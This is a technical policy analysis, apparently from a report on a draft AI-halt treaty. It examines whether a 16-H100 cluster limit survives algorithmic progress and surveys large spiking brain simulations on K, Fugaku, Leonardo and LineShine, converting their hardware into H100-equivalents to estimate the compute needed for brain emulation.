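The draft relies on an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. They let each unit of size and data count for more each year, and found the rate of improvement that best fitted models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes two other estimates, of about threefold and fourfold, one of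 which is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that had reached that level with the least computation so far. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgment. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

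These ranges are wide because the data are poor. Many developers don't disclose their training computation, and some lines rest on only a handful of models. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch mentions one line that implied a 30,000-fold improvement per year, which is not credible.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two measures of progress: how much less computation a fixed level of ability requires, and how much more ability a fixed amount of computation yields. Treaty drafters need the first to set a limit on cluster size, and the second to judge what people could train on clusters below it. The table below uses the first measure to show how many H100s could later match what 16 can train at the outset, in the same length of time (own arithmetic).

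| Years of progress | 2.2-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The number of chips needed in larger clusters falls in the same proportion. If it fell threefold a year, the 58,000 H100s needed to match Grok 4 in 100 days would drop to 16 in about seven and a half years. If it fell tenfold a year, this would take about three and a half years (own arithmetic).

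The lowest rate in the table comes from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares older and newer designs at several scales and finds that larger runs gain more. A single rate may therefore not apply to every cluster. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress may have reduced the computation needed by only a factor of 20, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a factor of 22,000. If small runs benefit less, small clusters might stay safe for longer.

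This is little reassurance about the treaty, because 16 H100s can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in less than a second, and the training runs that matter here are at least a million times larger. According to Epoch AI, the results imply about 2.2-fold progress a year at 10²³ FLOP, close to Ho and colleagues' figure. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this estimate is a long extrapolation, and it leaves out gains from better data.

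Better data may account for most of the recent progress. One technique is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability using 3 percent of the computation. A halt would leave many strong models in public hands, so a violator could use them to train smaller ones without inventing a new algorithm.

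Lowering the limit would not keep pace with improving algorithms for long. The draft's possible cut from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents would offset less than eight months of algorithmic progress at threefold a year (own arithmetic). *Keep the Future Human* would similarly let an international agency reduce its limits on computation as algorithms improve. Both approaches eventually fail because better algorithms make ordinary computers sufficient. At threefold a year and MIRI's rate of three to ten consumer PCs per H100, a single PC could do the work of the original 16 chips after about three and a half to four and a half years (own arithmetic), if the model fitted in its memory.

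Training efficiency can also improve in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in computation. Another advance of that size would reduce the safe cluster size from 16 chips to about two (own arithmetic), possibly before the treaty body knew about it. No fixed limit stays safe for long without the draft's ban on research into more efficient training, so 16 remains sensible only as far as governments can enforce that ban. To do so, they would have to detect small groups of researchers who may need few chips.

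### Sixteen or sixty-four

When MIRI announced the draft on a forum, one reader objected that a limit of 16 H100s was too low. He calculated that 16 H100s at 50 percent utilisation would need 1,981 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest known run, far longer than any halt. Since models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, he thought keeping them about 50 years out of reach would be enough. He allowed for a tenfold improvement in algorithms and arrived at a limit of about 64 H100s.

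MIRI's researchers replied that the reader should have used the chip's 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. That reduces 1,981 years to about 990 and his own limit from 64 chips to 32 (own arithmetic). They attributed most of the remaining disagreement to the two sides wanting to prevent different training runs, and referred him to their post on thresholds. MIRI's ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a cluster of 64 H100s could reach in six months.

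The reader's tenfold allowance for better algorithms also looks too small. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they improve tenfold in about two years (own arithmetic), so the allowance would be enough for a 50-year halt only if the research ban stopped nearly all progress. Another reader pointed out that algorithms had improved far more than tenfold over the previous 50 years.

Somebody else added that 16 H100s lack the memory for a frontier run in any case. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). At that rate, the cluster's 1,280 gigabytes would hold a model of about 80 billion parameters (own calculation), and many leading models are several times larger. An owner could move some of the data to slower storage, but the run would take longer. The lack of memory supports the reader's case for a higher limit if the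 concern is frontier-sized runs, but it gives less protection against smaller models that better algorithms have made dangerous.

At the other extreme, a reader of the post on thresholds thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 could do that much computation in just over a day. If he is right, no limit on clusters could work, and he concluded that a treaty should not depend on enforcing one.

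The reader who wanted 64 and the researchers who wanted 16 agreed on the formula but assumed different training runs and deadlines, so no single limit is "tight enough" for every purpose. To prevent a repeat of Grok 4's training run within two years, a government could allow just under 8,000 H100-equivalents at an uninspected site. To keep a run of 10²⁴ FLOP out of reach for the same time, it could allow no more than 16, and fewer each year if research continued. Both limits would have to be lower if developers could spread a run over several sites. A brain emulation that needed 1,000 H100-equivalents would fit under the limit of 8,000 but exceed the limit of 16 about sixtyfold.

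## Cortical-scale simulations run so far

Nobody has measured E, the number of chips an emulation would need, so the nearest evidence comes from cortical-scale simulations. Since 2013, research groups in Japan, Europe and China have run several on some of the world's largest computers. Two had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. All the simulations whose speeds are given below ran 15 to 2,400 times slower than real time.

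Neuron count alone is a poor guide to how much computing a simulation needs, because simulations also differ in how many synapses each neuron has, how much detail they compute for each neuron, and whether they store the synapses.

### A tenth of a cortex on the K computer

In 2013, researchers from Japan's RIKEN institute and Germany's Jülich research centre simulated 1.73 billion neurons joined by 10.4 trillion synapses on RIKEN's K computer. They used NEST, a free program for simulating networks of point neurons, and 82,944 processors, nearly the whole machine. One second of brain activity took 40 minutes to compute, a real-time factor of 2,400 (own arithmetic: 40 × 60). The researchers connected the neurons at random because they wanted to find the software's limits rather than model a particular brain. Their network had about 11 percent as many neurons as the human cortex, which has about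 16 billion.

*Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (2020) gives different figures for a cortex model on K, with 1.51 billion neurons and 16.8 trillion synapses. These probably describe a second configuration rather than a correction of the first. The 2013 figures work out at about 6,000 synapses per neuron and the 2020 figures at about 11,100 (own arithmetic). A machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold more neurons if each has fewer synapses. The 40 minutes applies to the network with 10.4 trillion synapses, not the one with 16.8 trillion.

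NEST runs as many simultaneous copies of the program, called processes, and each holds a share of the neurons. At that time, every process received the spikes of the entire network and discarded those with no targets in its own share, which wasted much of the communication. Jordan and colleagues rewrote this part in 2018 for exascale computers, which perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second. As *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the new version packs spikes into buffers and routes them between processes, so a process no longer has to receive every spike.

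*Dynamical Characteristics of Recurrent Neuronal Networks* (2021) cites Jordan and colleagues for the statement that networks larger than 10 percent of the human cortex were still out of reach. This can only be true of some kinds of network, because Igarashi and colleagues had already simulated 6.04 billion neurons, more than a third of the number in the human cortex, on the K computer (*Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, 2019).

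The human cortex is a folded sheet of about 2,500 square centimetres, and most connections within it are short. Igarashi and colleagues took advantage of this by cutting a flat sheet of 1,073 square centimetres into tiles and giving each computer one tile, so that a spike's targets were usually on the same computer or a nearby one. In the NEST benchmark, any neuron could connect to any other, so tiling would not keep a spike's targets nearby.

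The cerebellum is also a sheet, and Yamaura and colleagues used the same tiling method to simulate one at human scale, again on K's 82,944 processors. Bradley and Saad cite this run, which had 68 billion neurons and a real-time factor of about 600. To test the model, the team gave it the signals involved in a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene, and its neurons fired in patterns like those seen in animals.

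Yamaura and colleagues point out that the cerebellum has 80 percent of the brain's neurons in 10 percent of its mass. They reason that simulating a human-scale cerebellum accomplishes 80 percent of a human-scale whole-brain simulation, which is right only if one counts neurons. Most cells in the cerebellum are granule cells, which receive about four inputs each, whereas a cortical neuron receives thousands. Delivering spikes across synapses takes much of the computation and memory in a simulation, so a granule cell needs little of either. This is probably the main reason why a machine that could hold fewer than two billion neurons in a densely connected network could hold 68 billion in a simulated cerebellum.

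### What weak scaling measures

Papers on these runs nearly always report *weak scaling*. To measure it, researchers give each processor a fixed amount of brain, then add processors, so that the model grows with the machine. Ideally the run takes just as long at every size. In practice it gets slower, because more processors have to exchange more spikes and wait for one another. The usual measure is

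weak-scaling efficiency = time for the small run ÷ time for the large run

If a run takes 100 seconds on a few processors and 110 seconds on a thousand times as many, the efficiency is 91 percent.

Good weak scaling means that a bigger machine can simulate a bigger brain at the same speed, but it doesn't speed up the simulation of a given brain. If one tile of cortex runs 600 times slower than real time on one computer, a whole cortex of such tiles will run at least 600 times slower than real time on any number of computers. Igarashi and colleagues relied on weak scaling to project beyond their simulations on the K computer. They estimated that a full human cortex would need a model three times as large as theirs, and that a cortex and cerebellum together would need more than four times the computing resources.

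The relevant test for real-time simulation is *strong scaling*, in which researchers keep the model the same size and add processors to speed it up. Each processor then has fewer neurons to update but still has to exchange spikes with the others, so at some point adding processors no longer makes the simulation faster.

Feng and colleagues measured the weak scaling of CerebroSim, their simulator of the whole human brain, on LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen. They increased the number of nodes, the individual computers within the supercomputer, from 144 to 18,432. Weak-scaling efficiency was 91 percent for the simulation alone and 77 percent when they included the time to set up the network and shut it down.

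In a strong-scaling test, the complete model ran about 3.8 times as fast when the number of nodes quadrupled from 4,608 to 18,432, an efficiency of 94 percent. A model of half the brain scaled almost as well up to 9,216 nodes, at 93 percent, but its efficiency fell to 71 percent at 18,432 nodes because each node had too little computing to do while it waited for spikes to arrive. The full model, with twice as much work per node, had not reached that point, but it presumably would on a larger machine.

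### Human-scale counts of neurons

After K closed, the Japanese groups moved to its successor, Fugaku. RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) describes a simulation of the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses, which Igarashi and colleagues presented in 2022. The simulation reproduced beta and gamma waves, two rhythms found in the resting brain. RIKEN puts the run under a heading that refers to 86 billion neurons, but the simulation had slightly more than half that number.

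RIKEN calls this the world's first human-scale simulation. The same document predicts that whole-brain simulation will become feasible for mice by 2030 and for non-human primates by 2040. These forecasts are for simulations good enough for researchers to investigate whether they reproduce a real brain. That requires measurements of the brain's connections and activity, which a faster computer cannot supply. A mouse simulation of this kind is therefore expected years after the human-scale one, even though a mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and the simulated network is more than 600 times as large.

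The Digital Brain, which Lu and colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, reached the human brain's full 86 billion neurons. Feng and colleagues report that it had 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 3,503 nodes with 14,012 GPUs. A two-level routing scheme reduced the spike traffic between GPUs. The network had only about 560 synapses per neuron (own arithmetic), which saved memory. The next part explains another way it saved memory.

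CerebroSim has the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion. It ran on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes, using 11.2 million processor cores. Each node has two general-purpose processors with extra circuits for matrix arithmetic. LineShine has no GPUs, but the MIRI draft would still count it.

Feng and colleagues based the model on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. They gave each voxel a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They put 16 billion cortical neurons into 18,432 voxels, or roughly 870,000 each, and the other 70 billion into 1,536 voxels, or about 46 million each (own arithmetic). A second kind of scan, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, gave the probability that a neuron in one voxel connects to another voxel. This scan cannot show which individual neurons are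 connected, so the program picks them at random, along with the strengths and delays of their connections.

The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire models, about the simplest useful kind of point neuron. A neuron's voltage rises with each input, leaks away between inputs, and resets after a spike. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of synapses that learning depends on, because they think too little is known to set its rules across a whole brain.

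CerebroSim can therefore fairly be called "whole brain" by its number of neurons, but it probably has too few synapses. *Dynamical Characteristics of Recurrent Neuronal Networks* gives about 10,000 incoming connections per human cortical neuron. At that rate, the cortex's 16 billion neurons would have about 160 trillion synapses (own arithmetic), so the cortex alone should have more synapses than all of CerebroSim.

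Feng and colleagues also don't report CerebroSim's speed relative to real time, the most important figure for an emulation. The computing part of each weak-scaling run took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, but they don't report how much brain activity they simulated in that time. The real-time factor was about 2,900 if they simulated one second and about 29 if they simulated 100 seconds, so readers can't tell whether CerebroSim is faster or slower than the runs on K.

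Feng and colleagues report that the simulation sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, or 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is about 1.1 percent of the 18,432 nodes' peak performance (own arithmetic: 24.44 ÷ (18,432 × 0.1206)). Spike delivery mostly involves fetching scattered data from memory and doing very little arithmetic on each item.

The network is also poorly suited to the work. Its links come close to full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, but the average spike message was 357 bytes. CerebroSim therefore combines messages going the same way and sends spikes early if they are not due for some time. This improved the performance of the whole application by 59 to 262 percent compared with standard communication software.

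As a check on realism, the paper shows the firing of 5,638 neurons from four voxels in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The neurons fire steadily under normal conditions and in irregular clusters under conditions meant to imitate epilepsy. The sample is one neuron in about 15 million (own arithmetic), and the comparison doesn't use recordings from the person or people scanned. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their spiking output does not yet match real brain scans, and they regard this as a promising direction for research.

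### Stored and generated synapses

The simplest method is to store a record of every synapse in memory. *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity* (Knight and Nowotny, 2020) gives a minimum of 32 bits, or 4 bytes, per synapse. CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses would therefore need at least 400 terabytes, the memory of 5,000 H100s (own arithmetic). Real programs use several times more.

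Knight and Nowotny's alternative is *procedural connectivity*, in which the computer generates synapses when it needs them and then discards them. When a neuron fires, the program derives a starting number, or seed, from that neuron's identity and gives it to a random number generator, whose output determines the neuron's targets and the strength and delay of each connection. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so the program generates the same connections every time the neuron fires. This method requires more arithmetic but far less memory than storing the synapses.

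Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) used NEST GPU, a version of NEST for graphics processors, to simulate 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. NEST GPU stores information on individual synapses, but their paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, says that the Digital Brain, the largest GPU run, does not. The Digital Brain had 14 times as many GPUs, 373 times as many neurons and 18 times as many synapses (own arithmetic). The two runs therefore handled a similar number of synapses per GPU, and most of the difference in neurons per GPU comes from the NEST GPU run having more synapses per neuron (11,250).

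GPU memory limited the size of the Leonardo run. Each A100 GPU has 64 gigabytes and held 225,000 neurons with 2.53 billion synapses, which leaves about 25 bytes per synapse for all stored data (own arithmetic). Golosio and colleagues could move some of the tables that route spikes into the ordinary memory beside each GPU, but this slowed the simulation. They plot the speeds for each number of nodes. With the fastest memory setting, turning off spike recording cut simulation time by about 20 percent on average.

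The rules at CINECA, the centre that runs Leonardo, limited Golosio and colleagues to 256 nodes, so they estimated larger sizes with a dry run. In NEST GPU, each process builds its own part of the network without communicating with the others. Four processes can therefore build their parts of a network meant for thousands of processes, and the researchers can measure the time and memory this takes. They estimated that all 3,456 nodes of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses, which they put at about a tenth of those in the human cortex. A dry run does not simulate activity, so it cannot measure how fast such a network would run.

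From these results they project that JUPITER, an exascale machine in Jülich with newer GPUs and almost twice as many nodes, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Their paper contains no run of that size. The projected network would have 87 times as many neurons as the largest one they simulated and 39 times as many synapses (own arithmetic). It would still have less than a third of the synapses they estimate for the human cortex.

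Feng and colleagues don't state whether the full CerebroSim run, which simulated 100 trillion synapses, stored them or recreated them on demand. They describe a generator that recreates synapses, and in a test on 144 nodes it reduced memory use to 21.8 percent of the original, compared with 65 percent for a more compact index alone. But they also describe speeding up spike delivery by placing the array of synapses in the processors' fastest memory, which only makes sense if the synapses are stored.

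The complete model's memory needs suggest that it stores its synapses rather than generating them. It needs at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 27 bytes of memory per synapse (own arithmetic: 4,608 × 576 gigabytes ÷ 10¹⁴), close to the figure on Leonardo. If it generated its synapses, it should have fitted on fewer nodes. This is only a hint, because the neurons, the index and the message buffers also take up memory.

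The difference matters for emulation because the strengths of a living person's synapses depend on what has happened to that person, and no short formula would let a generator reproduce trillions of them from a seed. An emulation would have to store its synapses, perhaps in compressed form, and if it is to learn, it must also record how each one changes. A run that avoids storing synapses is therefore likely to understate the memory needed. The NEST runs on K and Leonardo are smaller but give a better measure of it.

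Memory on this scale exists in one place. The 18,432 nodes that CerebroSim used have 10.6 petabytes of memory in total, or about 66 bytes for each of 160 trillion cortical synapses (own arithmetic). That is more than twice what NEST GPU had available per synapse on Leonardo.

### A mouse cortex with branching neurons

The runs described so far all used point neurons. In November 2025 Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, run on Fugaku, that used compartmental neurons. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) describes how they built it. The Allen Institute supplied data on mouse cell types and on the connections among 86 regions of the cortex, and a new simulator called Neulite ran the model.

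Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron was a tree of hundreds of compartments. The model neurons are labeled "Perisomatic", meaning around the cell body, on Neulite's page. Their spike-producing ion channels are at the cell body, and their branches conduct signals passively. These model neurons are much more detailed than point neurons but simpler than neurons with active branches, which living cortical cells have.

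At full scale, the simulation took at most 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity. Arkhipov told GeekWire that very detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

Published figures differ on how many Fugaku nodes were used and how fast they ran. The paper's abstract gives 152,064 nodes and 7.13 petaflop/s for a benchmark. Feng and colleagues cite the same paper for 145,728 nodes and an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s, and say it demonstrated strong scaling to more than 150,000 nodes. The simplest explanation is that the smaller node count belongs to the mouse cortex simulation and the larger one to a separate scaling test. The two speeds may also come from different runs, or someone may have swapped two digits. The node counts differ by 4 percent and the speeds by less than 3 percent (own arithmetic). Both node counts are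 more than nine tenths of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes, and both speeds are below 2 percent of its ranked speed of 442 petaflop/s.

The team spread the mouse cortex simulation over 145,728 Fugaku nodes to make it faster, though it would have fit on fewer. Each node has 48 cores and 32 gigabytes of memory and held about 62 neurons on average (own arithmetic). In the 2013 run on K, by contrast, the researchers filled the machine's memory using NEST and accepted whatever speed resulted.

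Arkhipov later told GeekWire that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the full Fugaku system. It might well fit, but it has 667 times as many neurons as the mouse model. If computing time grew in proportion, simulating a second of macaque brain activity would take about 21,000 seconds, or nearly six hours (own arithmetic).

Arkhipov cautioned that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it "complete or accurate". The mouse model has no plasticity, its sensory input is crude, and it lacks neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how large groups of neurons respond. He attributes all three shortcomings to a lack of data. The cortex also contains only about 10 million of the 70 million neurons in the mouse's brain.

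### Why random wiring tests a machine

The randomly wired network on Leonardo is useful as a benchmark because the researchers can make it any size and know in advance how much memory it will need and about how many spikes it will produce. Every neuron receives 11,250 inputs, which the program picks at random from the whole network. Some neurons excite their targets and others inhibit them, and the two effects roughly cancel, so the neurons fire irregularly about eight times a second.

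It is also a demanding test of the links between processors. Each neuron has on average 11,250 targets scattered over 1,024 GPUs, or about 11 on each (own arithmetic), so practically every spike has to reach every GPU. Golosio and colleagues point out that in a real cortex many connections reach only a few hundred micrometres, and a limited fraction of neurons project to distant areas. They expect a more realistic network to run faster if the program places neighbouring neurons on the same GPU.

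However, real wiring loads processors unevenly. Feng and colleagues found that some regions fire much more and have denser connections than others, so the processors that hold them become bottlenecks while the rest wait. A random network spreads its load evenly, so it could overstate or understate the communication in an emulation, depending on how well engineers can match the brain's layout to the machine's.

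The benchmark cannot test whether the model works like a brain. Changing the random seed changes every connection in the network, but its size, firing rate and running time stay about the same. Changing every connection in a person's brain would change their memories and skills, or more likely erase them.

For the same reason, a large neuron count is easier to reach than it sounds. Li (2026), in *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture*, reports simulating a synthetic network of 860 million neurons on only 240 processor cores. That is half as many neurons as in the 2013 run on the K computer, but each neuron had only 1,000 connections, and the run covered a tenth of a second of activity. Li presents it as a test of capacity and claims no speed advantage over NEST.

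Models with realistic wiring are usually much smaller. Golosio and colleagues also ran a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with connections based on the animal's anatomy. The model represents each area by one square millimetre of cortex at its natural density. It has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, and on 32 older GPUs it ran about 15 times slower than real time. Even in this model, the anatomical data describe populations of cells, and the program draws the individual connections at random.

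The table lists the main runs and omits projections, such as the one for JUPITER. A dash marks a figure not given in the text above.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Real-time factor | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEST on K, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 | Anatomical wiring |
| Cerebellum on K | 68 billion | – | 82,944 processors | About 600 | The rest of the brain |
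| Cortex, thalamus and cerebellum on Fugaku | 45 billion | 35 trillion | – | – | Nearly half the brain's neurons |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | – | Storage of individual synapses |
| Macaque visual areas (NEST GPU) | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | About 15 | All but 1 mm² of each area |
| Random network on Leonardo (NEST GPU) | 230.4 million | 2.59 trillion | 1,024 GPUs | Shown only in a graph | Anatomical wiring |
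| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million, compartmental | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | At most 32 | Plasticity, neuromodulators, detailed sensory input |
| CerebroSim on LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Unknown (simulated time not reported) | Plasticity, wiring of individual neurons |

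## Simulations measured in the treaty's unit

The second premise is that an emulation needs more than N H100-equivalents, but modellers report their hardware in nodes, cores or petaflop/s. To convert these figures, we need each machine's peak speed and a rule for counting operations on numbers of different bit lengths. The rule matters most for the K computer.

### Supercomputers in H100-equivalents

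K had 82,944 processors, each capable of 128 billion 64-bit operations per second, for a total of 10.6 petaflop/s. TPP multiplies operations by bit length, which gives K about 679,000 TPP, or 43 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic: 10,617 × 64 ÷ 15,840). If a 64-bit operation counted the same as a 16-bit one, K would equal 11 H100s (10,617 ÷ 990). For physics that needs 64-bit precision, the figure might instead be 160, because an H100 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second.

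K counts as 11 in TFLOP/s, below the draft's limit of 16, but as 43 in TPP, far above it. Scher and colleagues specify that a cluster's capacity is "based on the sum of per-chip TPP", so 43 is the better reading. Their rule for training totals also favors the higher count, since it uses either the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The figure of 43 is too high as a measure of what K could do for an AI developer. K's processors were no faster with short numbers than with long ones, so it could have trained a model no faster than about 11 H100s. The draft doesn't cover chips as old as K's, but the same problem would arise with any newer processor that lacks a fast 16-bit mode.

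Fugaku is easier to convert because its processors handle 16-bit numbers four times as fast as 64-bit ones, so the TPP is the same at either precision. Its 64-bit peak is 537 petaflop/s, or about 2,200 H100-equivalents, and about 2,000 at its lower standard clock speed. JUPITER has roughly 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each containing a GPU with the H100's rated speed, so it equals about 24,000 H100s.

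Feng and colleagues give a 64-bit peak of 120.6 TFLOP/s per LineShine node, or about half an H100-equivalent. The rating would be higher if the node's matrix circuits were more than four times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 64-bit numbers. The table applies these conversions to the runs described earlier (own arithmetic, rounded).

| Run or machine | Hardware counted | Peak speed | H100-equivalents |
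|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual areas | 32 V100 GPUs | 4 petaflop/s (16-bit) | 4 |
| NEST and cerebellum runs on K | 82,944 processors | 10.6 petaflop/s (64-bit) | 43 |
| Random network on Leonardo | 1,024 A100 GPUs | 320 petaflop/s (16-bit) | 320 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 145,728 nodes | 492 petaflop/s (64-bit) | 2,000 |
| CerebroSim on LineShine | 18,432 nodes | 2,220 petaflop/s (64-bit) | 9,000 |
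| JUPITER (projection only) | About 24,000 GH200s | 24,000 petaflop/s (16-bit) | 24,000 |

The Digital Brain is missing because Feng and colleagues don't name the model of its 14,012 GPUs. If each was as fast as a V100, the run used about 1,800 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic).

These ratings poorly predict how large a network a machine can hold. The GPUs used on Leonardo have more than seven times K's rating but held a quarter as many synapses, 2.59 trillion against 10.4 trillion. K's advantage was its memory, which came to 16 gigabytes for each of its slow processors, or 1.3 petabytes in all, as much as 16,600 H100s (own arithmetic).

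### One cortex, counted three ways

The network that Golosio and colleagues project for JUPITER has 2 × 10¹⁰ point neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, or 5,000 per neuron. Suppose that each neuron fires five times a second on average, the program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and it must keep up with real time.

The firing rate is a mid-range choice. Golosio and colleagues give about ten spikes a second as the upper end for cortical neurons, and the neurons in their benchmark fire about eight times a second. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) uses 3.2 spikes a second for a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex. Both groups use time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which Schöfmann and colleagues describe as a common requirement for accuracy.

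With these assumptions, the computer must perform 2 × 10¹⁴ neuron updates (2 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 10,000 steps) and deliver 5 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events (10¹⁴ synapses × 5 spikes) every second (own arithmetic).

Updating a simple point neuron takes roughly ten operations: a few multiplications and additions for its voltage and input currents, then a comparison with the threshold. A synaptic event takes one or two. At ten operations per update and two per event, the total is 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic). At 50 operations per update, it would be 11 H100-equivalents. Simulators usually use 32-bit numbers, which count double in TPP, so these figures could instead be 6 and 22.

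Even so, three real H100s could not do the work. The H100's rated speed applies only to multiplying large matrices, the main operation in AI models. For other 32-bit arithmetic, its peak is about 67 TFLOP/s, so the simple version of the example would need about 45 H100s (own arithmetic).

Actual programs may also do far more arithmetic than the equations alone require. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflop/s for about 2,900 seconds, or 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. If its neurons needed as few operations as those in the example, that would have been enough to simulate about two hours of brain activity (own arithmetic), which is faster than real time. Feng and colleagues would presumably have mentioned such a speed, so it is more likely that the program does much more work per neuron, some of it to generate the random background input that each neuron receives. The estimate of 3 H100-equivalents is therefore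 close to a minimum.

Memory is a much larger requirement. The network has as many synapses as CerebroSim, so at Knight and Nowotny's minimum of 4 bytes per synapse, it would also fill the memory of 5,000 H100s. The table shows how this number grows with less compact storage (own arithmetic).

| Bytes per synapse | What the figure includes | Memory for 10¹⁴ synapses | H100s of 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
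| 4 | Minimum record | 0.4 petabytes | 5,000 |
| 7 | Strength (4), delay (1), target (2) | 0.7 petabytes | 8,750 |
| 12 | One static synapse in the DPSNN simulator | 1.2 petabytes | 15,000 |
| 17 | All GPU memory, densest run on Leonardo | 1.7 petabytes | 21,000 |
| 25 | All GPU memory, largest run on Leonardo | 2.5 petabytes | 31,000 |

The 7-byte record comes from Schöfmann and colleagues. Their program sorts neurons into small groups and numbers them within each group, so it needs only 2 bytes to identify a target. They also found that 2-byte strengths gave statistically correct activity, which would reduce the record to 5 bytes. The delay field is one byte, which can represent only 256 delays. That is enough for a square millimetre of cortex, but CerebroSim has delays of up to 354 steps, so a whole brain would need a longer field or coarser delays.

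General-purpose software stores more data per connection. *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023) lists six fields for each connection in NEST GPU, including the source neuron and the type of input. The 12-byte figure comes from *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019), which also reports a measured total of 25 to 32 bytes per synapse. Much of the difference arises while the program builds the network, when it briefly stores a copy of each synapse with both the sending and the receiving neuron, so a network can need more chips to set up than to run.

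Golosio and colleagues fitted 3.8 billion synapses on a 64-gigabyte GPU in their densest runs, so each synapse took at most 17 bytes, including its share of everything else in memory. They put fewer synapses on each GPU in their main runs because the tables for routing spikes grow with the number of GPUs, and they wanted a size that would still fit on the full machine. So 25 bytes is the safer figure for a very large network with today's software.

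The neurons add little memory. According to *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021), a model neuron easily takes up a kilobyte or more. At one kilobyte each, 20 billion neurons would need 0.02 petabytes, the memory of 250 H100s (own arithmetic).

To run in real time, the chips also have to move data between memory and processor quickly enough. For each synaptic event, the program reads the synapse's record, which is about 8 bytes if tightly packed. It then reads the target neuron's running total of input (4 bytes), adds the strength of the synapse and writes the new total back (another 4 bytes). At 16 bytes per event, the simulation moves 8 petabytes per second. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes per second, so this would take about 2,400 H100s running at full memory bandwidth (own arithmetic).

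At firing rates of 3.2 to 10 spikes per second, the result would range from 1,500 to 4,800 H100s. The neurons' voltages and currents could add another 1,900 if the program had to read 16 bytes per neuron from main memory and write them back at every step. However, much of this data might fit in the chips' small on-chip memory.

Scattered memory access creates a larger uncertainty. A GPU fetches memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes, even if the program needs only 4. If every running total were in a different block, each event would move about 72 bytes instead of 16, and the example would need about 11,000 H100s (own arithmetic). Good software can avoid some of this waste, but a neuron's targets are seldom next to one another in memory.

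Memory is therefore the largest of the three requirements, and running this network in real time needs about 5,000 to 31,000 H100s. Estimates in the papers discussed earlier imply that a human cortex has 1.6 to 3.5 times as many synapses as this network, so simulating one would need about 8,000 to 109,000 H100s (own arithmetic). That range excludes the cerebellum and the rest of the brain.

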